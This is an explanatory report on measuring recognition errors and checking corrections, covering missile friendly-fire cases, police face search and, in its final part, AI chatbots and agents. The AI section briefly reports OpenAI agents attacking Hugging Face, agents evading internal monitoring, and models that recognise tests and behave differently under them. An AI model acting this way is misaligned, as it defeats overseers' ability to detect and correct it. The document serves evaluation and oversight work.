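### Estimating errors from two incomplete lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch and mark 100 fish in a lake, put them back, and later catch another batch. If a tenth of the new batch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 1,000.

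The same reasoning works with lists of errors. In an invented example, defence lawyers in one state know of 20 wrongful arrests that followed a face search. Auditors, working separately, read through dropped prosecutions and find 15. Six people are on both lists.

1. The lawyers already knew about 6 of the auditors' 15 cases, or 40 per cent.
2. If the auditors' cases are typical, the lawyers know about 40 per cent of all the cases.
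3. Twenty is 40 per cent of 50, so there were about 50 wrongful arrests.
4. The two lists together name 29 different people, so about 21 are still unknown.

The estimated total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of cases on both: 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50. The estimate is rough because only six cases appear on both lists. A standard correction for small numbers reduces it to 47, with a 95 per cent interval from about 29, the number of known cases, to about 67.

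The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true for wrongful arrests. People with a solid alibi find lawyers more easily, and prosecutors are more likely to drop their cases. The lists below are the same as before, but the true total is 120.

| Wrongful arrests | True number | On the lawyers' list | On the auditors' list | On both |
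|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alibi | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Weak or no alibi | 100 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 120 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The formula still gives 50, because both lists are full of the same conspicuous cases. This large overlap makes them look more complete than they are. Most pairs of lists have this problem to some degree, so the estimate is usually too low and is safer to report as "at least about 50".

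Splitting the cases into groups helps a little. Among people with strong alibis, the formula gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which is right. Among the rest, nobody is on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. The assessor should report the number of errors in that group as unknown, because leaving the group out would hide most of the errors.

Mistakes in matching the lists push the estimate the other way. Press reports sometimes misname people or leave out surnames, so an assessor could easily count one person as two. If that happened to one of the six shared cases, the overlap would drop to five and the estimate would rise from 50 to 60. Entries that were not identification errors also inflate the estimate.

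Comparing the published national lists of wrongful arrests is a poor way to estimate how many cases they miss, because campaigners and newspapers learn of cases from the same lawsuits and from one another. The totals also can't be compared without names. CaraComp relays an Innocence Project count of seven confirmed misidentifications, and the Legal Aid Society has also counted seven, but its cases are wrongful arrests that it saw itself in New York City over five years. The city has about 2.5 per cent of the US population, and at least 17 cases are known nationally. Unless New York's police make far more of these mistakes than others, or Legal Aid defines them more broadly, the national count misses most of them.

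Pairs of lists are better when they come from organisations that have no contact. For missile batteries, one list could come from pilots who reported that a friendly radar had locked on to them, and the other from the batteries' recordings of aircraft that the computer labelled hostile. A lock-on doesn't always mean that the computer mislabelled the aircraft, so the assessor would have to check each case against the recordings. For the battalion that shot down Lieutenant White, the second list would have been empty, because its recorders were reportedly not working.

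Comparing two lists cannot account for errors that could not have appeared on either. For example, if an innocent person pleads guilty without ever hearing about the face search, the case will not be among the dropped prosecutions, and their lawyer will have no reason to list it as a misidentification.

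## Correcting an error and confirming that the correction worked

An organisation that knows about a recognition error can change a setting, the software, the training or the rules, or stop using the system. Any of these can leave other errors in place or create new ones. Commanders introduced the standby rule as a correction after the loss of the Tornado in 2003, but by Hawley's account it helped cause the launch at Lieutenant White's F/A-18 ten days later. One rehearsal with a false missile track on the screen would probably have exposed the danger.

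### What each correction costs

| Correction | Cost and speed | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Almost free, and takes effect at once | Fewer false matches mean more misses, and the reverse |
| Narrow the classification criteria | Cheap, if the enemy's weapons are known | Weapons that nobody expected |
| Repair the software | Often millions, over months or years | Faults nobody has found yet, and crews who trust the software too much |
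| Retrain people | Moderate, but repeats with every new crew | The software goes on making the error |
| Add a check | Staff time in every case | Errors that fool both checks |
| Restrict use | Lost leads or unprotected targets | Errors in the uses that remain |
| Replace the system | Tens of millions, over years | The new system's own errors |
| Suspend the system | The loss of everything it did well | The cause, unless someone uses the pause to find it |

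In the Tornado case, the battery's crew could have entered narrower missile criteria by hand with almost no effort. But if Iraq had bought a missile that those criteria did not cover, the battery might not have defended itself against it.

### Patriot's new software and command centre

The US Army made several corrections at once. It developed a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address faults found in Iraq. It also added a fire coordination centre to the battalion's command post, modelled on the room from which a Navy cruiser's crew fights. Until then, two people in a van had run each engagement. According to Hawley, the Army now accepted that this was "no longer viable". The centre would take over the decision to fire only if its staff could demonstrate that a fuller picture of the airspace led to better decisions, and that they could make those decisions in the few seconds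 available.

The Army tested the package in 2006, and crews again shot down friendly aircraft in the simulated battles. Some of the conditions behind the 2003 losses also recurred. The system dropped tracks or linked them wrongly, and units lost their network connections.

The test could not show which correction had failed, because the software and the command arrangement were both new and the undertrained crews had spent too little time on air battles, the skill under test. A better trial would have put four groups of crews through the same simulated raids, with trained and untrained crews on both the old software and the new. If well-trained crews shot down as many friendly aircraft with the new software as with the old, the Army would know that the software changes had not worked.

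The request to release the software mostly left out these problems. An assessor who finds such a request should therefore ask for the test report behind it and check whether the release came with conditions, such as extra training before units could use the software.

Hawley reported in 2007 that the Army planned better training before tests of the next two software versions and had tried out new unit training, which he called a tentative first step. He doubted that patches would be enough because the basic design had weaknesses that "might prove difficult and expensive to correct".

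Patriot's later record is hard to judge because armies do not publish how many friendly aircraft its computer mislabelled in Ukraine and the Gulf, where batteries have since fired at many missiles. In August 2024 a Ukrainian lawmaker, Mariana Bezuhla, claimed that a Patriot had shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s, but the air force did not confirm this. A low number of known shootdowns would not prove that the corrections worked, because the number also depends on how many friendly aircraft fly near the batteries and how well each country keeps them apart.

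### The Navy's repairs after *Gettysburg*

A year after the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting software faults in the Aegis air defence system, according to TWZ. That total covered Aegis software in general, so the share spent on identification friend or foe (IFF) is unknown. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

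The best part of this response was that the Navy looked beyond *Gettysburg*. It found the IFF fault "across the board", so repairing one ship would have left the same fault on others. Spending and initiatives measure effort, but they don't show whether the fix worked. The officers said the remaining software work was still in progress, and they gave no test results from the repaired ships.

The Navy could test the repair directly by flying friendly aircraft past the ship while each aircraft records its own IFF replies, then comparing those recordings with what the ship's screens displayed. The ship would need to be as busy as *Gettysburg* was that night, with other ships sharing radar data and a helicopter landing, because an intermittent fault may not appear on a quiet day. To test the new training, instructors could simulate an IFF failure as a friendly aircraft approaches, then compare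 how many crews fire among those who have had the training and those who have not yet had it.

If the Navy has also corrected the poor reporting of IFF faults on *Gettysburg*, the number of reported faults should rise at first. An assessor who sees more reports after a correction should check whether equipment is failing more often or sailors are reporting more of the failures.

### Raising the police threshold and lowering it again

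British police tried the easiest correction on their national face search, then undid it. According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones, the Home Office had draft results showing bias in the Police National Database (PND) software by March 2024. The data protection regulator learned of the problem 20 months later.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing National Police Chiefs' Council documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Ministers first learned of the bias in October, at about the time of the reversal.

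The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. The council's documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

But a possible match can be the wrong person, so the fall has two different explanations. The table shows an extreme version of each, per 100 searches. The left column assumes police photographs are as good as those in the National Physical Laboratory's test, where the system still found 92 per cent of the people in the gallery at a threshold of 0.90. The right column assumes they are so poor that most correct matches get low scores. Both columns assume no false matches at the higher threshold.

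| Per 100 searches | Good photographs | Poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right person returned at the lower threshold | 15 | 56 |
| Only wrong people returned at the lower threshold | 41 | 0 |
| Right person returned at the higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Right matches lost by raising it | 1 | 42 |

The higher threshold removed almost nothing but wrong leads if the left column is closer to the truth, but it also removed three-quarters of the correct ones if the right column is closer. The council could have found out which by checking a few hundred searches whose candidates disappeared under the higher threshold and counting how many of those candidates other evidence had confirmed. The reported documents give the number of lost leads but not how many were correct.

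Even the higher threshold would not have made the software fair, because at 0.90 the laboratory found unequal hit rates instead of unequal false positives.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but it is probably low. In the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of police searches returned a possible match, according to CaraComp, compared with 14 per cent under the stricter setting. The 74 per cent may include searches of other databases, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

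Jones said in a later answer that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The police therefore decide how many false matches to accept in return for more leads, although other people bear the consequences. The government plans an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). If that body had to approve changes to the threshold, forces could still argue for a lower one, but they would need evidence of the leads they had lost at the current one.

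### Is the replacement in service?

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the government has committed £26 million to a national face recognition system that will use it. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational testing early in 2026. On 25 March 2026 Jones was asked when forces would get the algorithm, and told Parliament only that testing would take place "in the coming months" and would inform later decisions.

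According to Bot Mutiny, the November 2026 inspection still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces were therefore very probably still using the old software when the inspectors visited. None of these documents describes the new algorithm as in routine use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Correspondence from the Minister of State for Policing Crime* (2026), a letter of 11 May on face recognition, is also worth reading for anyone checking its progress.

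The committee's chair, Lord Alton, had asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to use the new algorithm at the settings where the laboratory found no significant bias. That finding applies only to thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981, and the council could choose a lower threshold if forces again complain about lost leads.

While they waited, the police reissued their training and guidance, which reminded operators of safeguards that the Home Office says "have always been in place" but added no new check. The inspectors later found investigators who still thought that a search result was evidence. Alton also passed on an allegation that police had wrongly arrested a man after the bias became public.

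Home Office tests in 2022 of a system upgraded the year before found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but that false positives were still higher for women than for men. Counting only correct matches would have missed the remaining disparity.

Updating the existing product was another option. Version 5.9 of Cognitec's software has a newer algorithm than the version police use, according to Biometric Update. An update might have been quicker than a new national system, but it would have needed the same independent test.

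### Detroit's rules, applied to other cases

In June 2024, Detroit's police agreed to restrict their use of face searches to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020. According to the ACLU, which represented Williams, officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They may not hold such a lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The department also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

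The lineup rule deals directly with the problem that a witness may pick a lookalike whom the software has already found. An assessor can test it on paper by applying it to arrests made elsewhere:

| Arrested person | Would Detroit's rules have prevented the arrest? |
|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Yes. Police had no independent evidence before the lineup |
| Robert Dillon | Probably. A search of number plate records found no sign of him in the county |
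| Jalil Richardson | Probably, unless police had other evidence before the lineups |
| Jason Killinger | Only if the rules applied to a match made by a private casino's cameras |
| Kimberlee Williams | Probably not in the counties where nobody told detectives about the face search |

The rules would have worked best where officers knew that a face search had taken place and then relied on a witness. They depend on officers recording their searches and on someone outside the investigation deciding what counts as "independent". They do not change how many false matches the software makes.

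The absence of new wrongful arrests in Detroit would be weak evidence that the rules work. The city had three known cases in the five years from 2019 to 2023. At that rate, it would average about 1.5 more in the 29 months after the settlement, and the chance of seeing none would be nearly one in four even if nothing had changed. Recent cases may also not be public yet. The audit of past warrants is more useful because an auditor can repeat it on new warrants and compare how many had independent evidence before and after the settlement.

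### The pause in Essex

Essex Police chose to suspend its use of live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post by the ICO, the data protection regulator. The suspension came before the ICO audited the force, and the force and the regulator were still working on the risks in March 2026.

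A pause is the only correction that is certain to stop the false alerts. It was also practical for Essex, which gave up one tactic in one county. Suspending the PND search would have deprived forces across the country of some 25,000 searches a month, including those in murder cases. As a middle course, the police could have kept the low threshold for the most serious crimes and used the high one for everything else. That would also have provided a natural comparison of how many right and wrong leads each setting gave.

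Pausing a recognition system doesn't correct its errors. Before it sees new results, the force should write down what error rate it will accept to end the pause, in which groups and at which threshold. If it sets the standard afterward, it may be tempted to choose one that the system has already met.

Promises to improve need the same follow-up. The regulator made 107 recommendations to five police forces, which accepted all of them in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. An assessor should count how many the forces have carried out, which requires a second audit.

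### Rerunning the case that failed

The most direct test of a correction is to run the data from the original error through the corrected system. The Tornado's flight could be replayed through new Patriot software, but the F/A-18's flight probably could not, because of a lack of recordings.

Testers should first rerun the case on the old version, because a correct result from the new version is evidence that the correction worked only if the old version makes the original error again. Otherwise, the test has failed to recreate the conditions that caused the error, and the new version would probably have passed without any correction. This check matters most for intermittent faults like those on *Gettysburg*.

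A useful test of the correction would replay hundreds of friendly approaches at different speeds, heights and angles. Programmers could stop the computer from mislabelling one particular Tornado by excluding its exact speed and angle of descent, but the computer might still mislabel the next aircraft if it descended slightly faster.

### Looking for new errors

Testers then need to check cases that the old system handled correctly, including real targets, because any correction that makes a system more cautious can cause it to miss them. To test narrower Patriot criteria, they need to replay the flights of real anti-radiation missiles as well as friendly aircraft. Testing a new face search threshold requires searching for people known to be in the database, using the kind of blurred pictures that police get.

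A new check can cause errors by adding delay. If a second officer has to approve each launch, testers should measure how often the incoming missile arrives before approval is given.

The safest way to compare two versions of a face search is to run both on the same probe images for several months while showing operators only one set of results. Staff can then investigate cases where the versions disagree. They should also check a sample of cases where both returned the same person, because that person may be a lookalike.

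### How long to watch

A corrected system will often run for a while without an error, and the longer it does, the stronger the evidence that the correction worked. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record can be found by setting this chance to 5 per cent. For small rates, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

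To show that a corrected Patriot does better than in 2003, 3/*n* has to be below that year's rate of one shootdown in 20,500 coalition flights, which takes about 61,500 flights without a shootdown. That is one and a half times as many flights as in the original war. If a shootdown occurs while the Army is watching, the total goes up:

| Friendly aircraft shot down after the correction | Flights needed to show a rate below one in 20,500 |
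|---|---|
| 0 | 61,500 |
| 1 | 97,000 |
| 2 | 129,000 |

These figures treat the 2003 rate as exact, although it comes from only two events. The Army would need about 142,000 flights without another such event to rule out that 2003 was unlucky and the rate never changed. Bad luck is a concern because organisations usually make corrections after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably look better even without a correction.

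The flights also have to resemble those flown during the war, because even a hundred thousand peacetime flights past batteries that are not allowed to fire would provide no evidence about shootdowns.

Corrections to common errors are much easier to confirm. The old PND software had a false positive rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women at a threshold of 0.80. About 30 non-mated searches, each with a different Black woman and none producing a false match, would be enough to show that a new algorithm does better. Showing that its rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 such searches.

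When disasters are rare, a correction can be tested by counting the smaller errors that lead to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile battery's computer wrongly labels one friendly flight in 2,000 as hostile. Then 6,000 flights without a wrong label would show an improvement, and nobody would need to wait for a shootdown. The Army would have to record every label, including those that crews ignored, and establish afterwards what each aircraft was. The simulator tests would still be necessary, because fewer wrong labels would not prove that crews had become better at catching the ones that remain.

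## Applying these methods to AI systems now in use

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, produces text or actions instead of choosing a label from a list. People who rely on one still need to know how often it is wrong, and most of the problems that distort error rates for radars and cameras also affect error rates for these systems.

### Wrong answers and what to divide them by

Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, tests their factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the maximum effort setting. The firm calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate therefore shows how often the model guesses when it doesn't know, not the share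 of all questions it gets wrong.

The table gives three invented models the same 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 295 | 205 | 59% | 29.5% | 37.1% |
| B | 800 | 118 | 82 | 59% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| C | 300 | 210 | 490 | 30% | 21.0% | 41.2% |

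Models A and B have the same hallucination rate, but A gives two and a half times as many wrong answers as B. Model C has about half B's rate but still gives more wrong answers than B, because it can answer fewer questions correctly. Someone who has received an answer needs the figure in the last column, just as an officer who has received an alert needs the share of alerts that are false.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra could give no more wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra despite its higher rate of 59 per cent. If GPT-6 Astra answered half the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would need to answer only about 57 per cent correctly.

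A test of guessing also needs hard questions, because many of the questions people ask are easy. If a model answers 98 per cent of a user's questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, it answers only 1.2 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

The definition of an error can change within a single test. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all. Suppose that 75 answers in 100 debunk the claim, 15 express some doubt and 10 repeat it. The error rate is 25 per cent by the strict definition and 10 per cent by the loose one, so a comparison of chatbots with search engines has to use the same definition for both.

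### The chatbot in the test and the chatbot in use

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14 per cent of the answers given in October on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

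Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, through which other software sends questions directly to the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface that ordinary users see.

Testers have known for years that an AI model can give different answers through a developer interface than through its web chatbot. In January 2024, about 50 experts used developer interfaces to test five models on election questions and rated half of the answers inaccurate. A Las Vegas Sun article about the test mentioned this difference.

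A paired test could settle the dispute. The testers would send the same questions by both routes on the same day and compare the results question by question. Suppose they ask 300 questions, and the chatbot gets 80 wrong on both routes, 20 wrong only through the developer interface and 10 wrong only on the web. The error rates are 33 per cent through the developer interface and 30 per cent on the web. Only the 30 questions where the routes disagree help show which is better, and if the routes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about one time in ten. With these results, Anthropic's objection would explain very little of the error rate. It would explain a great deal if the chatbot had instead got 80 wrong only through the developer interface and 10 wrong only on the web.

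One question per route isn't enough, though. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on researchers studying how voters use chatbots. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, and were still working out how to analyse their data rigorously. Testers should therefore ask each question several times, from accounts with different histories, and treat the repeated answers as one cluster, like one volunteer's repeated passes in front of a camera.

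Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Testers would have to check this claim with new questions. If Copilot answered 11 of them without an error, that would be enough to show that its error rate had fallen below one in four. Showing a rate below one in 100 would take about 300 questions, again without an error.

Safety tests can miss even more if they cover only the version that a company is about to release. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, traces the problem behind the attack to a much earlier stage of development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the release version could not have caught the problem.

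Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that an agent combines a model with other software, called a harness, and that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the model alone therefore measures something like the software error of a face search, and a buyer who wants the system error has to test the whole agent.

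### Scanning for rare misuse

AI companies scan conversations for misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. Real cases are rare, so the base rate matters as much as it does for a missile battery surrounded by friendly aircraft.

Suppose a detector scans 10 million conversations, 100 of which are real misuse. It flags 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. That makes 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check them all.

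The company could raise the threshold or send the flagged conversations through a second, more careful detector:

| Set-up | Real cases found, of 100 | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One detector, higher threshold | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| Second detector that makes different errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second detector that makes similar errors | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

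In the third and fourth rows, the second detector catches 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations that reach it in the third row and 10 per cent in the fourth, where both detectors mistake the conversations of novelists and security teachers for real cases. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with lookalikes in a face search.

Missed cases are harder to count. The single detector misses 10 real cases among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, or about one in a million. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. It is more efficient to check the conversations that scored just below the threshold and to plant well-disguised cases of staged misuse in ordinary traffic.

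METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. Reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, had no monitoring when the testing began, though OpenAI has since changed this. A catch rate calculated from monitored activity would have left out those runs, just as Patriot's 1991 success rate left out the Scud that the battery never engaged. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

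Official guidance supports some of these methods, but none of the three documents discussed here sets a catch rate that a misuse detector has to reach. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them after release. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) treats whether a system keeps working as intended separately from security, legal compliance and effects on people. The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook includes a comparison of recent inputs with training data, which would show a company that users had begun asking about something new.

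### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

Laws on advanced AI now require companies to report some failures. The table compares these duties with the military inquiry and the police audit.

| Process | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military inquiry | The armed forces involved | Commanders and ministers, with a summary for the public | None fixed |
| Police audit | Nobody, because inspectors choose what to examine | The police force, and usually the public | None |
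| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | The state government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

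The Code of Practice makes the EU deadline more precise. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

These deadlines are far shorter than the delays in the recognition cases. The British public waited almost 14 months for the summary of the Tornado inquiry, and Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face search software 20 months after the Home Office had draft results. A 72-hour rule would have required a company to report a comparable finding, provided the finding counted as an incident.

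A harmful error by an AI system often would not count as a reportable incident. California's list of critical safety incidents includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or after a developer loses control of it, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not include a chatbot that sends thousands of voters to the wrong polling place. The EU's definition is broader and covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A wrongful arrest after a face search could therefore be reportable under the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include police face recognition.

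These definitions, apart from California's deception clause, mostly depend on harm that has already happened. They therefore leave out near misses, such as the missile from *Gettysburg* that nearly hit a second F/A-18, even though it is easier to check whether a correction works with near misses than with disasters.

A deadline also starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. A rise in reports could therefore be a sign of better monitoring, as with fault reports on the Navy's ships. Outsiders may find it hard to see a rise, because California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised annual summaries instead.

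### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can look for failures that companies don't have to report, if the companies let them in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. The assessors' terms differ, and the table compares METR's at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI, which are the most fully published.

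| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | The models, data and monitoring records that the agreed assessment needs |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Only in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
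| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. This right matters because readers can discount a conclusion if they know that something is missing. Readers of the first official account of the Kuwait shootdowns could not do this because they had no way of knowing what it left out.

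OpenAI's terms are stricter about conversations with staff. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI declines to attest. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

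The shootdown inquiries suggest that Von Arx has a good point. Sailors on *Gettysburg* knew the identification equipment was faulty but did not report it properly, and investigators might have missed this if they had interviewed only people chosen by the sailors' commanders.

Duration and purpose also vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may still be right, but an assessor should treat them as an internal quality check.

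METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the first results from Anthropic's arrangement, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

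The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker formal protection because Anthropic could veto the whole review, but the company redacted none of it. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, which contained much less sensitive information. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a review's independence, because it rises with the reviewers' access.

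Missing evidence matters when a finding is close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it was already above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

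British MPs then asked for the redacted material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Much like readers of the public summary of the Defense Science Board's secret Patriot report, the MPs have a conclusion from people who saw the evidence and must decide how far to trust them.

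### Open-ended answers, new versions and full logs

Some of these methods don't suit general-purpose AI. A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of classes, but a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways. An answer can also be partly right, for example if it names the right polling place but gives the wrong closing time. Testers can split an answer into separate facts, but a person or another AI model then has to mark each one.

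The marker makes mistakes too. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 per cent of answers wrong, and an automatic marker spots 80 per cent of the wrong answers but also marks 5 per cent of the right ones as wrong. The measured error rate will be 12.5 per cent (8 per cent from wrong answers and 4.5 per cent from right ones), so more than a third of the answers marked wrong are right. Testers can recover the true rate by having people recheck a sample to measure the marker's two rates, then calculating (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 10 per cent.

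A good marker can't help when nobody has agreed on the claim to be checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised statements about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests used for this. Apollo Research adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A tank classifier may fail in snow, as Project Maven's did, but it doesn't change its behaviour when it is being tested.

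Frequent updates can replace a model before testers finish measuring its rare errors. To show that a model makes a certain kind of error less than once in 10,000 answers, testers need about 30,000 answers without one. Two people checking 200 answers a day each would take 15 weeks, and OpenAI's model went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November. Testers could rerun a fixed set of questions on every version, adding new ones in case the old ones leak into the training data. They could also assess the company over a period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, whichever models the companies were using.

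Records of AI systems can be far better than those from radars and cameras. An AI company can keep the full text of a conversation, the version of the model and every action an agent took. With complete logs, an investigator can run the same input through both the old model and the corrected one, which was probably impossible for the flight of Lieutenant White's F/A-18.

A single replay isn't enough, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If the old version repeats the error in 5 of 100 attempts and the new one in none, the correction probably worked, since an unchanged model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding the error in all 100 attempts. If the old version repeats it only once in 100 attempts, that chance is about 37 per cent, and the investigator needs several hundred more attempts.

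Logs also have gaps. The company owns them and may delete them to protect users' privacy, and a developer gets no logs from a model that people download and run on their own computers. Logs don't record what happened after the conversation either. A log can show that a chatbot gave the wrong address for a polling station, but somebody would have to ask the voter to find out whether the error kept them from voting.
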